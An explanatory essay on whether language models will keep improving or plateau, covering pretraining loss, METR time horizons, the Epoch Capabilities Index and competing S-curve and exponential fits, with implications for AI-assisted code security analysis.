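# Continued gains or a plateau in language models, and what each means for AI-assisted code analysis

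## The question and the terms it needs

Software teams use language models, the kind of AI program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to read their code and report security flaws. These tools miss some real flaws, which may let an attacker in, and they raise false alarms, which take up engineers' time. New models come out every few months, and a team can usually swap one in for another, so anyone who relies on such a tool has to guess whether next year's model will make fewer of both mistakes. If it will, there is little sense in spending this year on elaborate software to catch the current model's errors, or on people to sort through its reports, but if it won't, both are worth paying for now.

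That guess depends on whether language models in general will keep improving at their present pace, speed up, or level off. People who disagree about this often mean different things by "plateau" and measure progress on different scales.

### Language models and how developers train them

A language model is a program that developers train to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes the core of modern AI as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. The two are equivalent because a program that predicts a text well can store it in little space, recording only what it failed to predict.

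In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over very large amounts of text and code and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. They track its progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gets the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and 2.3 for 10%. The pretraining loss, which some sources call log-perplexity, is the average over all the words in the test text.

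After pretraining, a model is good at continuing text but is not a good assistant. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and earns a reward when it succeeds, for example when the code it wrote passes its tests. The training then makes whatever earned the reward more likely. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge. The harness is the software around a model that gives it files, tools and instructions and checks its output.

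A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first, a preview of its model o1, in September 2024. The category is not sharply defined. The research group Epoch AI points out in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) that within the same few months developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, so it is hard to credit any one of these changes with what followed.

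People compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. For example, an online shop has one if it shows a customer's invoices to strangers because the program never checks who is requesting them. AI-assisted code analysis is the use of language models to read code and report likely vulnerabilities. The model may have to work through a project with many thousands of files. It also has to work out roughly what the software is supposed to allow, since code that looks harmless on its own may break a rule that the software's owners take for granted.

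### Three claims that people call a plateau

Someone who says that AI has hit a plateau may mean that new models are little or no better than the ones before, that models are still improving but more slowly, or that test scores are rising but users notice no difference. These are separate claims, and people often use evidence for one to support another.

The claim that progress has stopped drew attention in August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, when Newport wrote in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that the long-awaited model "seemed to be just fine". Disappointment with a single release is weak evidence of a halt, because one release may be a small step in a series that is still climbing. A flat line on a chart can also mislead, even though it looks like much better evidence, because the chart may cover only one ingredient of capability. For example, the blogger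 Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's own record of its pretraining loss as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). The models still improved a great deal in those years, almost entirely through later training and the shift to reasoning models.

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those are points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as their size suggests, the gap is slightly wider than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2024, and GPT-5. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not reflect.

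The flat stretch in pretraining loss also turned out not to be a permanent limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

Showing that progress has slowed requires comparing rates over time, and the answer can vary with the measure. Epoch AI looked at four measures of capability and found that progress on three had sped up since the arrival of reasoning models. The fourth, which it built from a set of unusual machine learning puzzles, had risen at a constant rate, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest change of pace could have gone unnoticed. Even a real slowdown would not be a halt, and for some purposes it might hardly matter. Suppose a code analysis tool finds 80 of 100 known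 vulnerabilities with one model, 90 with the next and 95 with the one after that. The gains shrink from ten to five, but the number of missed vulnerabilities halves each time, from 20 to 10 to 5. A team concerned with missed vulnerabilities would have no reason to call that a slowdown.

Another claim is that benchmark scores rise without users noticing an improvement. Testing this requires evidence from people's actual work. The founders of one code-scanning start-up reported in early 2025 that most new models had made no significant difference to their tool, despite good test results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar complaint about time horizons, using data from inside AI companies. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At an 80% success rate, the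 horizon extrapolated from benchmark scores was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

That is a very large gap, though the extrapolation may account for part of it. It is also compatible with steady improvement. By Naam's account, OpenAI's internal horizon grew between June and October 2026, but much more slowly than the forecasts had implied. Users can also fail to notice a gain because their tasks were easy enough for the old model, or because the trouble is in the harness, where a better model doesn't help.

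Users can also mistake a modest gain for a large one. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) felt that two models released in late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, had gotten "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", after which many harder coding problems suddenly became feasible. So a user's sense that progress has stalled or sped up is good evidence about that user's work but poor evidence about how fast models are improving.

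### Exponential growth and S-curves

Much of the dispute is about the shape of a curve. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. Suppose the longest task a model can finish takes a person one hour today, and that length doubles every year. It would be two hours next year, four the year after, and 1,024 hours after ten years, which is about six months of full-time work.

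An S-curve, or sigmoid, looks much like an exponential at first. For example, successive models a year apart might score 2, 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98 percent on a test. In the first few years the score more than doubles each time, and someone who saw only those years could easily mistake the growth for exponential. Then the yearly gains stop growing and eventually shrink to almost nothing. The curve's ceiling is the level it approaches but never passes, here 100%. Its inflection point is where it stops getting steeper and begins to flatten, here at 50%, where the yearly gains are largest.

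According to the Substack essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, exponential growth would mean that AI improves faster and faster in absolute terms without end, while logistic growth (the standard form of the S-curve) would mean slower improvement later and finally a plateau.

Large gains can still follow an inflection point. In the example above, nearly half of the total gain comes after it. A technology past its inflection point may still have its most useful years ahead, and a team that stopped upgrading its tools at the 50% mark would miss most of the benefit. In everyday use, the term means almost the opposite of its technical sense. Willison called those two models of late 2025 "an inflection point" to mean that progress was speeding up.

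A ceiling may come from the test rather than the model. A percentage score cannot exceed 100, so it must eventually flatten, however capable the models become. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) gives this as one reason why METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, began to measure the length of tasks. Length has no upper limit, so it could in principle show exponential growth if there is any.

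A deeper difficulty is that capability has no natural unit. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (the "y" is the vertical axis of a chart), illustrates this with a math test. Your chance of outscoring a certain person rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, the same numbers at which the S-curve above begins to flatten. A standard statistical model would convert them into equal steps of ability (zero, one, two). Those equal steps come from the model's assumptions, so you may not have gained the same amount of mathematical ability each time. The same is true of any index built this way. It is also true of pretraining loss, where an equal drop need not mean an equal gain in what a language model can do. People who disagree about whether progress is slowing may be using different vertical axes, so that is worth checking first.

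### The main positions

The dispute is at least two years old. In November 2024, one critic said that the "bigger is better" approach had been bound to hit a limit, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "There is no wall" (*Is AI's meteoric rise beginning to slow?*, AFP, carried by ABS-CBN, 2024). Both camps have since refined their views, and a third has become prominent.

**Steady or accelerating gains** is the view that models will keep improving at least as fast as they have, and probably faster, because AI now does part of the work of developing better AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, holds a strong version of this view, that AI systems may be improving themselves with little human help (recursive self-improvement, or RSI) within about a year.

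**A coming plateau** is the view that each source of improvement follows its own S-curve and that overall progress will flatten unless new breakthroughs keep arriving. Ge and colleagues argue that such a plateau is plausible, but they grant that continued exponential improvement is plausible too. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, reports that the AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, also concludes that scaling (using ever more data and computing power) is hitting limits.

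**Uneven gains.** Progress is fast on machine-checkable tasks, where a program can test whether an answer is right, and much slower on tasks that take human judgment to assess. The reason given is that reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is easy to produce and reliable only when a machine can check the answer. Epoch AI raises this as a limit on its own finding that progress has accelerated. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's latest results fit the same pattern.

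The third position is compatible with either of the others, since capability could improve quickly in mathematics and slowly in choosing research questions. It may matter most for code analysis, where a program can check some findings but others depend on what people intended. If a model reports that a certain input makes a program crash, another program can run that input to check. But if it reports that a junior employee can open the payroll records, no test can settle whether that is a vulnerability until someone says who was supposed to have access.

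## Measuring capability by the length of task a model can finish

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, and its chart of horizons against release dates has become the best-known evidence that language models are improving exponentially. The horizon is a statistical estimate produced in several steps, and understanding those steps makes its weaknesses easier to see.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

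*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four files. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. A program scores every answer.

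Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, then timed themselves on most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives a slow attempt less influence than the ordinary average would. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is one hour and the ordinary average is 75 minutes. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

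Each model attempted each task about eight times, inside a harness that gave it tools, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. To these results the researchers fitted a curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the task's length, t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-curve that turns any number into a probability. The fit produces two numbers for each model, h and β. When a task's length equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length would succeed on 65% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

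The last step is to plot each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this plot, and the line's slope gives the doubling time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its running results, explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster than people do. The human times are also for someone new to the project. On a small set of problems in METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A task that takes a contractor eight hours might therefore take a maintainer between half an hour and an hour and a half.

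A long task, in METR's sense, must also be hard to split up. Searching ten million words for a few hidden facts doesn't count, because many copies of a model could each search a part. By that standard, scanning a large program for simple mistakes is many short tasks, while tracing one permission rule through the whole system may be a long one.

### Horizons at 80% and 99%

Succeeding half the time is good enough if failures are cheap to spot and throw away. Anyone who has to rely on the answer without checking it needs a higher rate, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required rate goes up. Rearranging the formula, with logarithms to base 2 for the task lengths, gives the length at which a model succeeds with probability p:

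t = h / 2^(ln(p/(1 − p)) / β)

With the illustrative slope of 0.6, raising the success rate from 50% to 80% requires halving the task length 2.3 times, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Reaching 99% requires 7.7 halvings, so the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of two hours and a 99% horizon of three minutes.

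The 80% figure agrees well with published results. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a factor of 5.5.

The 99% figure is much less reliable because it extends the fitted curve beyond the published horizons, which stop at 80%. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones. A few broken tasks could also ruin the result, because even a perfect model would score only 98% if two in a hundred were impossible to pass.

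The answer also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility that the success rate halves with each fixed addition to the task's length. On that curve, the model with the ten-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of about three hours and a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, three times the logistic figure. METR's 80% horizons are closer to the logistic curve, but there are no published measurements at 99% to decide between the two.

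Letting the model try again helps less than it would if every attempt were an independent coin toss, in which case five attempts would include at least one success 97% of the time. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So even with a perfect way of recognizing success, repeated attempts would have solved only about two-thirds of these tasks.

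The 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at nearly the same pace, so the ratio between them has stayed about the same and can be expressed as a delay. If the slope stays at 0.6 and horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon will reach today's 50% horizon in about nine months, and the 99% horizon will reach it in about two and a half years. If progress stops before then, models will stay unreliable on tasks they now complete half the time.

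### How the results developed

In the 2025 paper, horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for o3 (early 2025). They doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). Kwa and colleagues calculated that if this trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, enlarged the task set to 228 tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. On the new set, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the old set for the same period and mostly the same models. The trend became steeper because the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose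 by 55%.

The starting year matters even more than the task set, as these doubling times of the 50% horizon show:

| Trend starts in | 2025 task set | January 2026 task set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (using old estimates for the earliest models) |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and one of 89 days multiplies it by 17. In both columns, the doubling time is shorter for later starting years. Since the tasks barely change within a column, this is decent evidence that growth has sped up, although the trends since 2024 are based on few models.

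METR updated its measurements again on November 20, 2026, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes tasks far longer than any in the earlier sets. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. At that pace, models would go from tasks that take a 40-hour week to tasks that take a working month in about seven more months. They would reach that point in 2027, at least a year before the earliest date in the 2025 forecast.

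Trends within a single task set are better evidence of acceleration than the sequence of estimates from seven months to 131 days to 3.6 months (about 110 days). The drop from 131 to 110 days is smaller than the one METR produced in January mainly by changing its tasks.

### Saturation and wide intervals

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models usually failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval for its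 predecessor, Opus 4.5, ran from just under 3 hours to about 12. Since May 2026, METR has labelled measurements above 16 hours on that task set unreliable.

An estimate this vague can still be informative. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the leading model's time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026. After the Opus 4.6 results, Cotra raised that guess to more than 100 hours.

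The data were sparse even before saturation. In 2025, when the best models had horizons between one and four hours, METR had only 14 samples in that range, according to *How to game the METR plot*. The samples' topics were public, so a developer could have trained its models on similar material, even by accident, and raised their measured horizons.

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them takes many hours of skilled work. METR typically collects about four human attempts per task, so a 40-hour task would take about 160 hours. Sixteen such tasks would take more human time than the entire 2025 study. This helps explain why most of the human times in the November set are estimates.

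### Errors in the human times

Estimated task lengths were already common in the January 2026 set. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. METR's calculation still treats every length as exactly known.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, since a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR averages only the times of successful human attempts, which can make hard tasks look shorter than they are. Taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28 to 47%.

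The doubling time holds up so well because it depends on ratios. If every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, every horizon is also 2.3 times as long, and the line moves up without getting steeper. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at recent rates the error would shift a predicted date by only four or five months. An error that grew with task length would be more serious because it would change the slope. For example, if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

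### When ten times longer is not ten times harder

A task that takes a person longer isn't always harder for a model, so even perfect human times would be an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. METR's formula assumes that this difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They found that difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes over most of the range but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes.

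On these tasks, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though METR's chart shows the two steps as equal. Where difficulty rises slowly with task length, a small improvement in a model can lengthen its horizon a lot. The revised curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's method did, on all twelve measures tried. Much of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

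Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it to minutes, and rescaled the plot to match METR's chart, the two were almost identical. METR may have charted ability on these tasks well but put slightly wrong times on the vertical axis.

This result matters more for the future, because nobody knows how difficulty rises with length among tasks longer than about 30 hours. There may be more ranges where it rises slowly, or some where it rises steeply. Where it rises slowly, horizons would jump without much improvement in the models. Where it rises steeply, horizons would seem to stall even if the models kept improving at the same rate, and the chart would show a plateau caused by the choice of tasks.

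### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The main alternative, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, does without human times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed its way of combining benchmarks, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fit estimates all of these numbers together, so it can compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models link the benchmarks, for example by having taken both.

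The fit does not determine the scale's zero point or the size of a unit. Epoch AI sets both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations. A ten-point gain is therefore half the difference between those two models' scores, which is harder to picture than an hour of work.

The ECI covers a wider range of capability than any single test because it can add harder benchmarks as older ones saturate. It is still less reliable for the most capable models, since few models do well on the newest benchmarks and the difficulty of those benchmarks is uncertain. It also reduces each model to a single number, which could mislead someone choosing a model for code analysis. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves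 images, while Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

### Why one line is straight and the other exponential

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models had risen in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, while METR's horizons grow exponentially. The two findings are compatible because the formulas have almost the same form, with METR's log h and log t in place of the index's C and D. The index therefore behaves like the logarithm of a horizon, and the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity rises in a straight line.

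Ho and colleagues also estimated a conversion from capability to horizon, which fits METR's data fairly well:

h = exp(3.69C − 4.58), with h in minutes

GPT-4's capability of 1.60 on the index converts to a horizon of just under four minutes, and GPT-5's 2.65 converts to about three hours. Another step of the same size would bring the horizon to about 145 hours, adding 142 hours where the first step added about three. With the same conversion, a gain of 0.55 units a year means the horizon doubles about every four months, close to the 131 days that METR found for models since 2023.

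Epoch AI therefore took the logarithm of METR's horizons before checking whether the horizons and the index had accelerated. Neither scale shows the true growth in capability, because capability has no natural unit.

The choice of scale affects what people would call a slowdown. If the index began to rise at half its present rate, the horizon would still grow exponentially, but it would double every eight months instead of every four. People could correctly call that either a slowdown or continued exponential growth.

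## Why the same data fit both endless growth and a plateau

People who agree on a vertical axis can still draw very different curves through the same points. Imagine two series of models whose time horizons both start at 1 hour. In one, the horizon doubles every four months without end. In the other, it follows an S-curve that starts at almost the same pace but has a ceiling of 64 hours. With h in hours and t in months, the formulas are:

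exponential: h = 2^(t/4)

S-curve: h = 64 / (1 + 63 × 2^(−t/4))

| Month | Exponential (hours) | S-curve (hours) | S-curve as a share of the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 8 | 4 | 3.8 | 96% |
| 12 | 8 | 7.2 | 90% |
| 16 | 16 | 13 | 81% |
| 20 | 32 | 22 | 67% |
| 24 | 64 | 32 | 50% |
| 36 | 512 | 57 | 11% |

The S-curve reaches its inflection point around month 24. It is hard to distinguish from the exponential during the first year, but by the end of the third year the exponential is nine times as high.

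Measurements of real models are much too rough to show the early gap between the two curves, which is only 10% at month 12. METR estimates a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes, or from about half the estimate to more than twice. Even at month 24, a measurement of 32 hours with the same relative error would have an interval of 17 to 73 hours, which still includes the exponential curve's 64 hours.

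Several measurements tell you more than one. METR also gives every model mostly the same tasks, so part of the error is shared and cancels when you compare models. This helps in estimating the growth rate but not much in estimating the ceiling. If the ceiling were 640 hours instead of 64, the S-curve would be at 7.9 hours in month 12 instead of 7.2, so a 10% error would be enough to confuse the two ceilings. METR gives this sensitivity as a reason for not fitting S-curves to its data. Its other reason is that growth has shown no sign of slowing. That reason is weaker, because the early part of an S-curve shows no obvious sign of slowing either.

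The date of the slowdown varies much less than the ceiling. In this example, each doubling of the ceiling delays the inflection point by four months, so a ceiling ten times as high delays it by only 13 months. Two people could therefore disagree greatly about how capable models will become and still expect progress to slow at about the same time.

Curve-fitting software will return a precise ceiling and date even from a handful of early points, because the standard S-curve has only three adjustable numbers. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), a paper on forecasting with such curves, calls this "spurious certainty", because the precision comes from assuming the shape. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the procedure allows, so their ceilings are often too low. The survey therefore advises forecasters to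 prefer the fit with the highest ceiling. It also describes a study in which Debecker and Modis ran 35,000 fits on simulated data to find out how the uncertainty depends on the noise and on how much of the curve the data cover.

### An inflection point in June 2025

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's results, mainly to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. Kwa and colleagues had considered an S-curve in the original study but dismissed a near-term plateau because the fit put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues used 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and got an inflection point of June 6, 2025, already eight months in the past.

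The ceiling this implies is twice the curve's height at its inflection point, so METR's figures allow a rough estimate of it. The leading models before and after that date were o3, with a horizon of 94 minutes in METR's later figures for its original tasks, and Grok 4, with 109. The curve must therefore pass through roughly 100 minutes in June 2025, which puts the ceiling near 200 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model in the data, had a horizon of 173 minutes.

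The fit depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured error. They minimized the squared error in minutes, while METR minimizes it in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, the newest models account for almost all of the squared error. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 10% is an error of 17 minutes, which adds about 300 to the sum of squares. Predicting twice GPT-4's measured horizon of 5.4 minutes adds only 29, and predicting ten times GPT-2's 2 seconds adds less than 0.1. In logarithms the order is reversed, and the tenfold miss on GPT-2 is by far the largest error of the three.

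METR's choice isn't obviously better for forecasting. A 2019 model that could handle two-second tasks may have little to do with progress in 2027, and METR's line gives it as much weight as the latest release. But the choice does explain why the S-curve appears to fit so much better. Its mean squared error is 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because they chose their curve to make this error small and METR did not. They also acknowledge that they measured the errors on the same models they used for fitting. A typical miss of 5 minutes also means little when METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes.

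A fairer test is to compare the ceiling with models that were not in the data. METR had published one such result seven weeks before the paper's date: Opus 4.5, at 289 minutes on the original tasks. That is well above 200 minutes, although its interval (110 to 1,268) was wide enough to include the ceiling. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file for the models that followed:

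| Model | Release | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 | 3.3–13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 | 5.3–60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 | 3.9–11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 | 3.1–12.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 | 8.5–55.1 |

METR took these measurements on its January 2026 task set, which gives somewhat longer horizons than the old one. The change raised o3's horizon by 29% and GPT-5's by 55%, so a 200-minute ceiling on the old tasks might correspond to 4.3 to 5.2 hours on the new ones. The estimates for all five models are above that range, and for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the whole interval is above it.

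The individual estimates are uncertain, though. In a note on how modelling choices affect its results, METR (2026) reports that dropping the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Using other reasonable curves for success against task length cuts it by up to 35%. Errors in the human times might account for another 30%, and METR can't rule out 60%. Better results can even lower the estimate. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. Even so, a cut of 60% would leave Opus 4.6 at 4.8 hours, well above 200 minutes.

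So the June 2025 inflection point was almost certainly wrong. The blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the paper first in a "hall of fame" of S-curves that people saw too early. The runners-up are official solar power forecasts, which repeatedly showed installations leveling off, and United Nations projections, which repeatedly showed falling birth rates stabilizing.

Forecasters who extrapolated the exponential also guessed too low, though by much less. METR's long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra's guess was higher, at 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of around 40. By November, METR put the best public models at about a work week.

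### Why multiplied S-curves can look exponential

Ge and colleagues also propose a model with two parts, and it is the more interesting half of their paper. One S-curve represents the base model, including its pretraining, and the other represents the ability to reason at length:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The reasoning term is zero for models without that training. The parts multiply because reasoning boosts whatever the base model can already do. The fitted inflection points are November 21, 2024, for the base curve and June 6, 2026, for the reasoning curve. The resulting forecast is close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then levels off.

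Ge and colleagues' theorem explains how a plateau could follow years of apparently exponential growth. An S-curve grows by a nearly constant percentage while it is far below its ceiling. Suppose three technologies each multiply capability by a factor that grows 20% a month. Capability then grows 73% a month (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73). When one technology levels off, its factor stays fixed, and the other two keep capability growing 44% a month. When a second levels off, growth falls to 20%, and when the third does, growth stops. Ge and colleagues prove this for any number of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Growth stays rapid until the last inflection point, and a chart of it could look like a noisy exponential.

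In this setup, however, percentage growth only ever falls, because every technology is there from the start and they drop out one at a time. METR's doubling times have become shorter since 2023. S-curves can produce that only if a new one starts contributing partway through, as reasoning does from September 2024 in the fitted model. The theory is then about how often such breakthroughs arrive. Ge and colleagues more or less say this when they interpret METR's exponential forecast as a prediction that new breakthroughs will keep coming, and the point holds even if their dates are wrong.

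The two-part model's dates are probably wrong too, but the evidence is weaker. With a doubling time of about 200 days, METR's original trend reaches roughly six to eight hours by July 2026. An S-curve less than doubles after its inflection point, so the product of two S-curves grows less than fourfold once both have passed theirs. That puts the model's ceiling below 32 hours, and probably well below, because the base curve had been flattening for a year and a half. The work week that METR reported in November is longer than that. But METR had changed its tasks again, most of the human times were estimates, and Kinniment and colleagues warn in the update's title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

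The paper's title became more assertive while its data got older. The February version was called *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially? A Competing Hypothesis*. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, lists it among its 2026 position papers as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract still gives the goal as showing how fragile exponential forecasts are, and the analysis supports that more modest claim much better than it supports the new title.

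### Four curves that agree about the past

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis from early 2026, argues that conclusions about the trend are fragile, without arguing for a plateau. It uses the January 2026 task set and models up to GPT-5.2. Unlike METR's own analysis, it estimates the horizons and their trend in one step and lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and uses the data to narrow that range, so its forecasts are ranges too.

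The author tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic curve makes growth faster than exponential, a power law can be faster or slower, and a saturating curve has a ceiling. All four fit about equally well, and a standard score for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about six points, too little to choose between them. They disagree about when models will reach a 50% horizon of one month, or of 125 years, a length that some forecasters associate with fully automated programming:

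| Shape | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

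The dates are averages, with 95% ranges in brackets. Each range is narrow because it assumes the shape of the curve is right, so the forecasts look more certain than they are. For one-month tasks, the straight line's range ends in May 2029, but if the saturating curve is right, models will probably never reach tasks that long.

METR replied that the test left out models from before 2023, and that some of these shapes would fit the longer record poorly. When the author added the older models, the scores were even closer together, within about three points. However, the older models also added a visible kink that no single smooth curve fits well.

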